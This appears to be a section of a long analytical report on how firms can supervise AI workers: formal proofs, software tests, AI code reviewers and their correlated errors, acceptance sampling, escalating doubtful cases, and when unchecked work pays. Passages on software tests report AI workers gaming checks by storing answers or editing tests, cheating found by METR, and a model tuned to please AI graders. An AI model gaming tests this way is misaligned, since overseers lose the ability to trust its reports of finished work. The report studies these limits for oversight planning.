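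The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and two programs had confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched Mathlib's statement exactly. Several checkers written in different programming languages had accepted the proof. Using different checkers mattered because Lean had had a bug in the part that guarantees correctness. Two of the checkers also come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof.

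The human check shrank from millions of lines to a few for the Riemann hypothesis, but it doesn't always shrink that far. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, discusses an AI-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a famously long theorem. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, most of them also written by AI, and the blogger had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully. A draft statement of the Hodge conjecture needs more than 10,000 lines.

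A wrong statement can look convincing. Xena gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that doesn't exclude zero, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ refutes it. Lean accepts the statement as well formed, but nobody could prove it, so the mistake would be discovered. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous because Lean will accept its proof. OpenAI released 290 theorems with Lean code in October 2026, and for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who knew only that the paper came with Lean code could easily assume so.

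According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), mathematicians can't check every result they rely on, so they tend to trust papers by people they know or in journals they respect. Formal proof lets them build on work by strangers, including AI workers. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) is generally optimistic about AI's role, but warns that a rush to formalise everything would probably do lasting damage.

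A firm can use proof checkers on any requirement it can state as precisely as a theorem, for example, that a program never writes outside its own memory. The third premise is false for such work. Hardly anyone could state the requirements for a market analysis or a legal memo that precisely.

### What software tests leave out

A test suite is a list of examples with the results a program should give. Suppose a client wants a program that counts the working days between two dates, and the suite contains 50 pairs of dates. A program that passes may still go wrong on a pair outside the suite, such as one that spans a public holiday on a Sunday. It may also be slow, insecure or impossible for anyone else to maintain. And if the client wanted the first day counted but the tester assumed otherwise, a correct program would fail.

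Adding more examples helps, but nobody can test everything. A program that takes two 32-bit numbers has 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup> possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take 585 years. Testers therefore choose the inputs they think might cause trouble, and they miss problems they didn't anticipate.

An AI worker can also pass the tests without doing the job. In the example, it could write a program that looks up the 50 stored answers, or edit the tests. Training that rewards passing tests also rewards such tricks unless the developers detect them. The cheating METR found on its longest tasks suggests this is a practical problem. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, sees a similar problem in OpenAI's newest model, which seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, whether or not the user wanted it.

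Keeping the tests secret prevents an AI worker from storing the answers. It doesn't help with requirements that the tests leave out, which is one reason the maintainers in METR's study rejected so many changes that had passed. If the AI worker writes both the tests and the code, any misreading of its instructions will probably appear in both, and the code will pass. A supervisor can catch the misreading by reading the tests, much as mathematicians read the formal statement, but tests are usually longer and less complete, so this saves less time.

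In science, an experiment can serve as the test, but somebody has to interpret it. The survey by Ding and colleagues cites A-Lab, a robotic laboratory whose team reported making dozens of new inorganic compounds. Other scientists later questioned how the compounds had been identified. Even computer experiments are often hard to repeat. Of 24 research systems examined in the survey, 83% had publicly released code, but only 38% came with the random seeds or records needed to reproduce a run.

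### AI reviewers of code

When no test or proof can show whether a result is correct, a firm can have another AI worker review it. Researchers have measured this best in code review.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026) asked in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* whether AI could both write and review code with little or no human supervision. They collected 1,000 old code changes from 98 open-source projects. Each change had introduced a bug that people later confirmed. The original human reviewers had spotted the bug in half of the changes, and in the other half people found it only after the project had accepted the change. The researchers showed the AI reviewers each project as it stood at the time, without telling them that there was a bug to find.

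The best reviewer, Claude Opus 5, mentioned the bug in one of its top five comments in 71.9% of cases, compared with 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier. A review by Opus 5 took about ten minutes and cost $2.97, less than a GDPval grader is paid for four minutes of work.

By the same measure, people caught 50%. The study's design set that figure by including 500 bugs that reviewers had caught and 500 they had missed, although the projects' histories also contained roughly equal numbers of each. The data exclude bugs that nobody has found, so the true detection rates of both people and AI may be lower. The combined rate is more useful to a firm. Opus 5 found 64.2% of the bugs that the original reviewers had missed, which raises the total to 82.1%. An AI reviewer is worth $3 to these projects, but nearly a fifth of the known bugs would still get past both.

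People were much better than AI reviewers at spotting code that would be hard to maintain, but worse at spotting severe bugs. The AI reviewers had more trouble with large changes and with bugs that depended on code elsewhere in the project. Some believed misleading comments or descriptions, which is a serious weakness if the AI worker that wrote the code also wrote the description. Human reviewers of AI-written code seem to rely more on running it, but Opus 5 ran code in only 9.7% of its steps.

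Performance was up to 25.5% lower on 800 changes from two large private codebases at one company. There, 23% of the bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46% in the open-source projects, but that difference explained only a fifth of the drop in performance. Models may also have seen some of the open-source code in training, and reviewing the company's code takes knowledge that its engineers have and a model lacks.

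A firm can get better supervision by spending more chip time on each review, but the returns diminish quickly. Telling the AI reviewer to explore the code more thoroughly improved detection by 5.8% at 1.1 times the cost, while using several agents improved it by 4.7% at 5.55 times the cost. Letting one small model reason for longer raised its detection rate from 36% to 57%, but at 23 times the cost.

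### False alarms and a wide range of results

An AI reviewer's comments also take time to read. In Yang and colleagues' study, Opus 5 wrote about 1,200 words per review, which takes nearly five minutes to read at 250 words a minute. Another AI worker could act on the comments instead of a person, but it might change code that was already correct.

*CR-Bench* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) found that AI reviewers designed to catch every problem also raise many spurious ones. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) reports that only about 5% of the comments on that test were valid at high detection rates. If each comment took a minute to consider, a supervisor would spend about 20 minutes for every real problem. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), developers adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions from AI agents, a significantly lower share than for suggestions from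 people. The AI suggestions they adopted increased the size and complexity of the code more than the human ones did.

Detection rates differ widely between studies. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) tested eight review agents and Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, on known defects from popular projects. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* lists results from two other tests, c-CRAB and Code Review Bench, and adds its own results for files of standing instructions that tell AI workers how a project works.

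| Test | Share of known problems caught |
|---|---|
| Code Review Bench | 73–77% (best tool) |
| Yang and colleagues, open-source projects | 71.9% (best model) |
| *CR-Bench-v2* | about 33% (best agents), 8.1% (Gemini Code Assist) |
| c-CRAB | 20–32% (single tools), 41.5% (four tools together) |
| *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, instruction files | 1.3–3.9% (three agents) |

The results differ partly because the studies count different things as problems. c-CRAB builds its tests from human reviewers' comments, so an AI reviewer gets no credit for finding a real fault that the humans didn't mention. Yang and colleagues count only confirmed bugs, which favours reviewers that concentrate on whether code works.

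The AI reviewers did worst on the instruction files. Human reviewers had objected to trivial, unjustified or invented content, but the AI reviewers raised only one of the 146 objections about trivial content and none of those about invented content. They did slightly better on outdated instructions, catching 6–7%, because they could compare the file with the current code. Most of the other objections relied on knowledge that developers had not written down. Anthropic's staff have written thousands of standing instructions, which may reduce how much supervising they have to do, but a faulty one could affect many AI workers before anybody noticed.

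### Reviewers that miss the same errors

A firm might hope to make up for one weak reviewer by adding a second. Two reviewers that each catch 80% of errors together miss only 4% if their misses are independent, since the second catches 80% of what the first lets through. If both miss exactly the same errors, they miss 20%, and the second review is wasted. For two reviewers with detection rates $d_1$ and $d_2$, the share of errors that both miss is

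$$(1-d_1)(1-d_2) + \rho\sqrt{d_1(1-d_1)\,d_2(1-d_2)}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses, with 0 for independence and 1, in this example, for identical misses.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses this formula and reports the correlation for 15 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) that judged whether claims were true. The correlation between the models' written answers averaged 0.25. At that correlation, two reviewers that each catch 80% of errors would together miss 8%, twice as many as independent reviewers would.

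Using models from different families (usually from different developers) is a natural remedy. With one method of reading verdicts from the models' internal activity, this lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. In the example, the same drop in correlation would cut the shared misses from 9.8% to 8.2%. Raising both detection rates from 80% to 90% at the original correlation would cut them to 4.2%, so a firm should usually put accuracy before variety when choosing reviewers.

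Larger panels have the same problem. If every pair of $n$ judges has an average error correlation of $\bar\rho$, the panel is worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}$$

independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.391 among nine AI judges, which makes the panel worth 2.18. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 2.6. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, or 51 cases, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found less overlap among ten open-weight judges, but when all ten agreed, their agreement still carried only as much evidence as 3.5 independent votes.

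Most of these studies asked models for verdicts on fixed questions, and code reviewers that can run programs might make more varied mistakes. The c-CRAB results suggest that these reviewers still miss many of the same problems. Each of the four tools caught at least 20% of the problems, so together they would have caught at least 59% if their mistakes were independent, but they caught only 41.5%. Some problems may be too hard for any of the tools, but the supervisor still can't rely on combining them to catch those problems.

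A model reviewing its own work often fails to correct errors that it can correct when someone else supplies them. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that this happened 64.5% of the time on average. Prompting a model with a word such as "wait" removed most of these failures, so the models often had the knowledge to correct the errors but didn't use it.

Having a fresh copy of the same model review the work may not help much. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and writing by Claude. The reviewer did not do significantly better in a clean session, without the conversation that had produced the work. One review by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, while two separate reviews by Claude found 42.7%. But the mixed pair didn't do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the benefit may have come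 from GPT-5.4 being a more capable reviewer, not from using two different models.

Firms can detect some shared errors without human help. Gorbett and colleagues asked each model about a claim and, separately, about its opposite, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, so two models that each accept both share an error. At one setting, up to 37% of the claims that two models agreed to accept were false, and this method could prove that at least 11% were. It can't detect the error when a model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, which is mostly how models trained to be consistent fail.

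### Judging research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI reviewers can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research is better, which is harder to judge than whether code works. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Experienced researchers scored them out of five, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. The test uses 92 pairs of proposals on which the researchers were strongly confident and the scores differed by at least two points, so it leaves out close calls.

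Claude Fable 5, the best model in August 2026, preferred the same proposal as the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher and 50% for guessing. Claude Opus 5, the best reviewer in Yang and colleagues' test, scored near chance, as did OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Almost all the models scored within two standard deviations of chance. Sarah Wang's *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026) reports a November rerun in which two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

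With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten points, so the test can't reliably rank the models or show that Fable 5 did better than guessing. The researchers' judgments weren't very reliable either, since they agreed with one another only 53% of the time before discussing the proposals. One reader of the *TASTE* post on the forum LessWrong objected that the judges lacked the resources to form a considered opinion. A supervisor reading proposals alone might therefore be little better than the models, and reliable verdicts may take several people and a discussion.

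Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap, since Fable 5 scored 69% on pairs that answered different research questions. AI workers can already do useful safety research when a machine can measure the result. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI workers look for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad model behaviour that public benchmarks can score, such as deception and sycophancy. The workers' best methods significantly reduced all ten. A laboratory could run many AI workers on problems like these, but would still need people to decide which other research was worth doing.

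### Can AI checking keep pace?

*The End of Code Review* (2026) makes the strongest case for replacing human reviewers. It argues that AI agents can already do everything code review is for, at lower cost, and that human reviewers reading AI-written code on a screen provide "no genuine assurance". On this view, supervision limits output only at companies that insist on human review, because their code has to wait in a review queue.

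The speed of progress supports this. The share of bugs that the AI reviewer missed nearly halved in five months, from 52.3% with Opus 4.6 to 28.1% with Opus 5. If that rate continued, a firm could double its code changes about every five and a half months without letting more bugs past its AI reviewer, assuming each change contained as many bugs as before. The software company that took ten months to double its output would let fewer bugs through. At Anthropic, where the number of merged changes rose twelvefold in four months, about seven times as many bugs would get through unless each change contained fewer of them.

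Others expect AI checking to create false confidence. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models share more of their errors, as do models from the same developer. A firm's AI reviewers could then agree more and more often while the remaining errors became harder for any of them to find. That agreement would also give people less reason to look for errors. Gorbett and colleagues' results show how misleading agreement can be when a large share of the accepted claims are false.

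Existing tests of code review can't settle this dispute, because they mostly measure how well AI finds mistakes that people made. The code changes Yang and colleagues used date from 2015 to 2026, so people wrote most of them. In a factory without human supervision, the reviewer would have to find bugs that a similar model had just written and failed to notice. A better test would collect faults from recent AI-written code that had passed both its tests and an AI review, and measure how many another model could find and how many only people could.

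## Checking a sample, or only the doubtful cases

When neither a test nor an AI reviewer can determine whether results are good, a firm can still save its supervisors' time by having them check only some results. They might check a random sample and judge the whole batch by it, or the AI worker might send them only the results it is unsure about. If either method worked for most valuable tasks, the third premise would be false, because it implies that human checking has to grow with output.

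### Acceptance sampling

Harold Dodge, who helped to popularise acceptance sampling, reasoned that an inspector should pick a random sample from each lot and use it to accept or reject the whole lot. NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, from the US standards institute's statistics handbook, explains the method using bullets in the Second World War. Testing a bullet means firing it, so the US military would have had none left to ship if it had tested them all, but guns might have failed in battle if it had tested none. According to the handbook, firms sample when testing destroys the product, or when inspecting everything would cost too much or take too long. The last two reasons apply to AI work that takes a person 109 minutes to check, as in GDPval.

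If AI workers have a success rate of $p$, the chance that $n$ randomly chosen results are all correct is $p^n$, the same formula as for a task of $n$ steps. A firm that wants 95% confidence makes $n$ large enough that, at a success rate of only 99%, a clean sample would turn up at most one time in twenty:

$$0.99^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} = 298.07$$

Checking 299 results and finding no faults gives 95% confidence that the fault rate is below 1%. The number of checks doesn't depend on the size of the batch, so 299 are enough for ten thousand results or ten million. PEX Network's *Pocket Stats, part 3* approximates the sample size as three divided by the fault rate. It also warns that checking 100 results to rule out a fault rate of one in a hundred gives only 63% confidence, even though it sounds sensible.

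At 109 minutes each, 299 checks take 543 hours. Checking all ten thousand results would take about 18,000 hours, and checking ten million would take about 18 million hours.

The formula holds only if every result had the same chance of being in the sample. The first 299 results of the month would be a poor sample, for example, because they may all come from one easy client. It also helps to choose the sample after the work is finished, so that an AI worker can't take more care over the results that a person will see. Quality Digest derives the formula for a practically infinite lot. Smaller batches need slightly fewer checks, such as 258 for a batch of 1,000 results, so the formula is safe to use for them too.

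A more doubtful assumption is that reviewers recognise every fault. If they catch 70% of faults, the firm needs 427 clean results for the same confidence. If they catch 30%, it needs about 1,000. The doctors caught about that share of faults in AI-drafted replies to patients. A larger sample won't help find faults that nobody can spot by looking at the result.

A sample of 299 with no faults is also hard to get. Work with a fault rate of 0.5%, well within the standard, would pass only 22% of the time. Even at 0.1%, it would pass 74% of the time. Allowing up to two faults in a sample of 628 gives the same 95% confidence and raises that 74% to 97%, but requires about twice as many checks. On eight-hour tasks, where leading models fail about a fifth of the time, a reviewer would usually find a fault within the first few results, and the firm would then have to reject the batch or check all of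 it. Sampling can replace full review only where AI workers already make very few mistakes.

### What a clean sample leaves out

Ruling out rarer faults takes far more checking. The table gives the number of clean results needed for 95% confidence, assuming a work-year of 2,000 hours.

| Fault rate to rule out | Clean results needed | Time at 1 minute each | Time at 109 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
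| 1 in 100 | 299 | 5 hours | 543 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 50 hours | 2.7 work-years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 499 hours | 27 work-years |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 2.5 work-years | 272 work-years |

If a firm produces 100,000 results a year and only one is faulty, it would have to check 95,000 of them to be 95% sure of finding the faulty one.

Tests of AI safety have the same problem. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) examines eight sets of prompts designed to make a model produce something harmful. Seven are large enough to rule out a harm rate of 1%. But a model that responds harmfully to one in every 1,000 prompts would have a 73% chance of a clean result on StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts.

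Breaking a rare disaster into stages can reduce the number of tests needed to estimate how often it happens. Suppose an AI worker can pay a large sum into the wrong account only if it misreads the payee, ignores a warning and then skips a confirmation. If each step happens in one in 50 of the cases that reach it, the disaster happens once in 125,000 payments. The firm can estimate each chance from about a thousand test runs that start at that stage, so 3,000 runs replace several hundred thousand. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) builds on this old method, called multilevel splitting, to certify the risk of AI agents. The method works only for disasters whose stages somebody has thought of, and the money could reach the wrong account in some other way.

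A system can also do well on average but badly in some categories. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) examined a system that uses a language model to extract facts about patients' lives, such as their housing and substance use, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across the 28 categories. To show a fault rate below 1% in every category, a firm would need to check 299 results in each, or 8,372 in total, and find no faults. The paper's own method uses the results of earlier checks to choose the next one. It learned to concentrate on the weak categories without being told beforehand which they were, so it needs fewer checks to find faults.

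Samples used in practice are often much smaller than 299. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) describes a team of AI agents that finds studies of human-AI collaboration and combines their results. The researchers checked 30 papers at each of three steps, which they call a sanity check. A separate AI auditor checked the figures taken from 30 papers and found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes. Even if the auditor missed nothing, 30 clean papers rule out only fault rates above 9.5%. In *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026), a study of 40 software systems, reviewers checked every item from the smaller automated steps but at most 40 items per system from the two largest, so a system with thousands of items needed no more checking on those steps than one with 40. The reviewers still made 17,428 judgments across the first two stages of the study.

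A clean sample is weak evidence about a different model or a new mix of tasks, so the firm has to take a new sample when either changes. Suppose a firm has 20 kinds of work and switches to a new model every two months. It needs 120 samples a year. At 109 minutes per result, checking them takes about 65,000 hours, or 33 full-time reviewers. The firm needs the same number of reviewers whether its AI workers produce a million results a year or a hundred million, but twice as many if it takes on twice as many kinds of work.

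Copies of one model also share its flaws, so a flaw that the sample missed can affect every AI worker at once. Suppose a tax rate changes on 1 January, but the AI workers that write a firm's invoices keep using the old rate. A sample of December's invoices would contain no errors, yet every January invoice would be wrong. Human bookkeepers make mistakes too, but they are less likely to all make the same one at the same time. Once a reviewer finds the flaw, though, a single corrected instruction can fix it for every copy.

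Checking a sample leaves most of the faults in a large batch undetected. With a fault rate of 0.5%, ten million results include 50,000 faulty ones, and a sample of 299 will contain one or two of them. The firm's statistical confidence in the batch doesn't help the customers who receive the others. To catch individual faults without checking everything, the firm needs a way to tell which results are likely to be faulty.

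### Passing doubtful cases to a person

An AI worker could point the supervisor to the results most likely to be wrong. Two numbers determine how well this works: the share of results it passes on, $x$, and the error rate among the rest, $y$. If the passed-on results include a share $c$ of all the faults, then

$$y = \frac{(1-p)(1-c)}{1-x}$$

Suppose 200 of 1,000 results are faulty, and the AI worker passes on 250 results for human review, including 160 of the faulty ones. The share passed on, $x$, is then 25%. The other 750 results contain 40 faults, so their error rate, $y$, is 5.3%. If the AI worker had picked 250 results at random, the error rate among the rest would have stayed at about 20%.

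The supervisor now checks a quarter as many results. For the earlier firm with 1,000 supervisors, this would raise the number of AI workers it could supervise from 10,000 to about 26,700, provided the doubtful cases took no longer to check than the others. Quality would fall somewhat, because a reviewer who repairs 70% of the faults in the results they check would leave 88 faults in use after checking only the doubtful cases, compared with 60 after checking everything.

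How doubtful a result must be before a person should see it depends on what a mistake would cost. Using an unchecked result costs $(1-\hat p)L$ on average, where $\hat p$ is the AI worker's own estimate that the result is correct and $L$ is the loss per error. Passing it on costs $v$, the checking cost. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, prove that the cheapest rule, for a model whose estimates are accurate, is to pass on a result whenever

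$$\hat p < 1 - \frac{v}{L}$$

If a check costs $86, as in GDPval, and a mistake costs $344, the AI worker should ask for help when it is less than 75% sure. If a mistake costs $8,600, it should ask when it is less than 99% sure, and the supervisor may have to check nearly everything.

An overconfident model requests help too rarely. If its confidence is 95% but it is right only 80% of the time, a rule to request help below 90% confidence will never trigger. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, studied agents that hand a task to a stronger model partway through, and similarly concluded that how well a model's confidence matches its actual success matters more than a cleverer system for assigning tasks. The study found that the main danger comes from cases where the model is "confidently wrong".

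### How well models know what they don't know

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures one form of this self-knowledge with *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a set of factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The test rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones, and doesn't penalise declining to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly, including those it declined or answered only partly. The rate shows how often a model guesses when it should have declined to answer.

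Rates varied widely among leading models in autumn 2026. In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol.

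We can work out $x$ and $y$ for three of the models from these rates and the overall scores, if we count every question that a model declined or only partly answered as one passed to a person.

| Model | Hallucination rate | Correct | Passed on ($x$) | Error rate among the rest ($y$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 48% | 50% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 58% | 37% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 65% | 17% | 21% |

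Opus 5.5 gives the most correct answers of the three, but it would be the worst choice for a firm that relied on the model to refer doubtful questions to people. Out of 10,000 questions, it would refer about 1,700 to people and answer about 1,700 others wrongly. Argon would refer about 5,000 and answer about 200 wrongly, so a firm that chose it would have few errors but would still need people for half the questions.

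A newer model can also be more likely to guess when it doesn't know the answer. Carbon gets ten percentage points more questions right than Argon but guesses more often in such cases, and the rate for OpenAI's models rose from 50% with GPT-6 Astra to 59% with GPT-6.2 Astra. A firm that sets its threshold for one model therefore has to measure it again when it switches to another.

Recalling facts is only a small part of most jobs, and an AI worker with a web browser can look up what it doesn't know. Noticing that it has misunderstood a request is harder. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave coding agents chains of 20 requests and checked their work against hidden requirements. The agents ran tests before 97% of submissions, but submissions that followed a passing test run still failed 8.3% of the time, compared with 8.6% for all submissions. The tests missed these failures because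 the agents tested what they had written instead of what the request had asked for.

Of the failures, 59% followed a passing run. These figures imply that about 61% of all submissions followed a passing run. A supervisor who checked only the other 39% of submissions would see 41% of the failures, barely more than in a random sample of the same size.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that models also vary widely in when they ask for help. They gave eight models decisions that people had already made, such as whether to approve a loan, and told them how accurate a prediction was likely to be. GPT-5-mini acted on its own more than half the time once the stated accuracy passed about 53%. GPT-5-nano, from the same family, did so only above 91%, and two other models would have asked for help more than half the time even if they were certain to be right. When the models had to estimate their own accuracy,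 they were overconfident in 66% of the cases tested.

Averages can hide these mistakes. GPT-5-mini's estimate of its own accuracy was 80% overall, close to the true 78%, but it was 38 points too low on one group of loan decisions and 27 points too high on one group of toxic comments. Most of the models were small or old by late 2026 standards, so the exact figures matter less than how widely the errors varied.

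### Training models to ask for help

Part of the problem is easy to fix, because a model can be trained to compare the costs of acting and asking. GPT-5-mini made the cheaper choice 65% of the time at first, and 87% when it could reason for longer and the prompt stated what a mistake would cost. After training on worked examples, the small model Qwen3.5-9B chose correctly in all but one borderline case, even on a type of decision left out of the training. But it was still being told its accuracy. Without that figure, it made one up and chose correctly only about 84% of the time, because the training had not taught it to judge its own work.

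In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a small agent to state its confidence at each step of text games and simulated shopping tasks, rewarding it when its confidence matched the final outcome. A standard measure of such predictions is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5. Training on recorded attempts raised the agent's AUROC from near 0.5 to between 0.68 and 0.85.

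The next table estimates how much those scores would help a supervisor if 20% of results were faulty and the AI worker sent the supervisor the 25% it was least certain about. The estimates assume that the confidence scores of good and faulty results follow bell curves of equal width.

| AUROC | Share of faults passed on | Error rate among the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 25% | 20% |
| 0.68 | 43% | 15% |
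| 0.85 | 66% | 9% |
| 0.93 | 80% | 5.3% |

So even the best of these agents would leave errors at nearly twice the rate in the worked example. The trained agent could predict from its first step which tasks it would fail, but it was less good at distinguishing good attempts from bad ones at the same task. Predicting failure is useful by itself, because it lets a firm avoid paying for attempts that were bound to fail.

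Firms can also limit what the AI worker has to judge. *LoMASA* (2026) describes a sales assistant that prepares quotes for business customers. It passes doubtful cases from a fast model to a slower one and then to a person, and the thresholds for passing a case on are set to reach a target error rate. Ordinary code handles all the numbers, so prices don't depend on a model's confidence in its arithmetic.

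### Work that can grow without more supervisors

Sending people only the doubtful cases reduces their workload, but it still grows with output. If they check 25% of the results, ten times as many results mean ten times as many checks. They also can't catch faults in results they never see. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) uses an automated judge's confidence to choose which AI responses people should review, so that no more than a set share of the unsafe ones goes unreviewed. In one of its two test sets, 30% of the responses were unsafe. To miss at most a tenth of those, people would have to review at least 27% of all the responses, even if the judge ranked them perfectly. That minimum can fall only if a smaller share of the responses is unsafe.

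Sampling does let a firm increase output without adding supervisors, but only for large batches of similar work in which faults are rare, recognisable and minor enough to leave uncorrected. Sorting support requests, tagging photographs and copying figures from standard forms can all meet these conditions. For such work, a firm could have AI workers refer the few cases they can't handle to its staff, and sample the rest to check that $y$ stays low. If better models made the doubtful cases rarer as fast as output grew, the same staff could supervise any number of AI workers.

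Legal memos, market plans and new software features are too varied to sample as a batch, so thirty good memos are weak evidence about the next one. Drug doses are uniform enough to sample, but a single wrong one can kill, and a hospital would have to check hundreds of thousands of doses without finding an error to show that errors were rare enough. In both cases, people still have to check more results as the AI workers produce more.

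## When it pays to use AI work that nobody has checked

Even if the number of results to check grows with output, a firm can escape the supervision limit by using results without checking them. The argument's fourth premise is that this loses money on average. It does when a check costs less than the damage it prevents, but for a lot of everyday work the check costs more.

### The break-even loss

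Without a check, each result causes an average loss of $(1-p)L$, where $p$ is the success rate and $L$ is the loss per error. A check costs $v$ and catches a share $d$ of the faults, each of which then costs $R$ to redo. The faults it misses still cost $L$. With a check, the average cost per result is therefore

$$v + (1-p)\bigl[dR + (1-d)L\bigr]$$

Comparing the two costs, a check isn't worth its price when

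$$v > (1-p)\,d\,(L-R), \quad\text{which means}\quad L < R + \frac{v}{(1-p)\,d}$$

Suppose a check costs $20, 5% of results are faulty, the reviewer catches 70% of the faults, and redoing a faulty result costs $10. Checking then saves money only if an uncaught fault costs more than $10 + $20/0.035, or about $580. If each uncaught fault costs $300, a hundred unchecked results cause $1,500 of damage, while checking them all brings the total cost to $2,485. If each uncaught fault costs $2,000, checking cuts the total from $10,000 to about $5,000.

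The table gives the break-even loss for this $20 check and for one that costs $86, which is the average cost of judging one result in GDPval. The other figures stay the same.

| Share of results that are faulty | $20 check | $86 check |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $150 | $620 |
| 5% | $580 | $2,500 |
| 1% | $2,900 | $12,300 |
| 0.1% | $28,600 | $122,900 |

The break-even loss rises almost in proportion as faults become rarer, so the fourth premise weakens as models improve. It also weakens when reviewers miss more faults. If they catch only 30% of them, as the doctors who checked AI-drafted messages did, the break-even loss in the first example rises from $580 to about $1,340. A firm with losses between those figures should either improve its reviews or stop paying for them.

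A cheaper check can be worth its cost when a thorough one isn't. If a $5 glance catches 35% of the faults, it is worth doing whenever a fault would cost more than about $300. Many results that nobody examines closely will therefore still get a quick look.

### When a person would do better

Unchecked AI work must also beat the work of a person, who makes mistakes too. Let $G$ be the saving from using an AI worker instead of a person for one task, and $p_h$ the person's success rate. If the person is more reliable, unchecked AI work is the better choice only when

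$$L < \frac{G}{p_h - p}$$

If the AI worker is cheaper than the person and at least as reliable, it is the better choice however large the loss from a mistake, provided its mistakes are no worse than the person's.

The next table applies both conditions to five tasks. The amounts are illustrative and assume that the AI worker is wrong 5% of the time and a person 2%, that a reviewer catches 70% of faults, and that redoing a result costs half as much as checking it.

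| Task | Cost of a check | Saving over a person | Loss per error | A check pays above | A person beats unchecked AI above | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer reply | $1 | $3 | $10 | $29 | $100 | Unchecked AI |
| Prototype | $60 | $1,000 | $200 | $1,740 | $33,000 | Unchecked AI |
| Court filing | $600 | $2,400 | $100,000 | $17,400 | $80,000 | AI with a check |
| $40 refund | $2 | $1 | $40 | $58 | $33 | A person, unchecked |
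| $5,000 payment | $2 | $1 | $5,000 | $58 | $33 | A person, with a check |

A wrong reply to a customer usually costs little because the customer writes again. The same figures would be badly wrong for a reply about a medicine. People who try out a prototype soon discover what doesn't work. Even if 40% of prototypes were faulty, a separate check would save money only if each faulty one caused a loss of more than about $240. The risk is that somebody puts the prototype into regular use, where each error causes a larger loss, and nobody redoes the calculation.

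The court filing fails both conditions. A filing that cites an invented case can cost the client the case and the lawyer a fine, so two hours of checking are worth the expense. The refund shows why a firm needs both conditions. Checking it costs more than it saves, but the firm shouldn't leave it to an unchecked AI worker either, because the AI worker saves $1 per refund and its extra errors cost $1.20. The larger payment costs least when one person enters it and another checks it.

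### Rare and very large losses

The loss per error is an average, and a few disasters can account for most of it. Suppose ordinary faults occur in 5% of results and cost $100 each, and a $20 check prevents only about $3 in losses per result. If one result in 100,000 also causes a $10 million disaster, and the check would catch 70% of those, it prevents about $73 in losses per result, and skipping it is a serious mistake.

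A firm can't easily learn this from experience. A firm that uses 10,000 results a year has a 90% chance of getting through the year without a disaster, and skipping the checks will then look like the right decision in its records.

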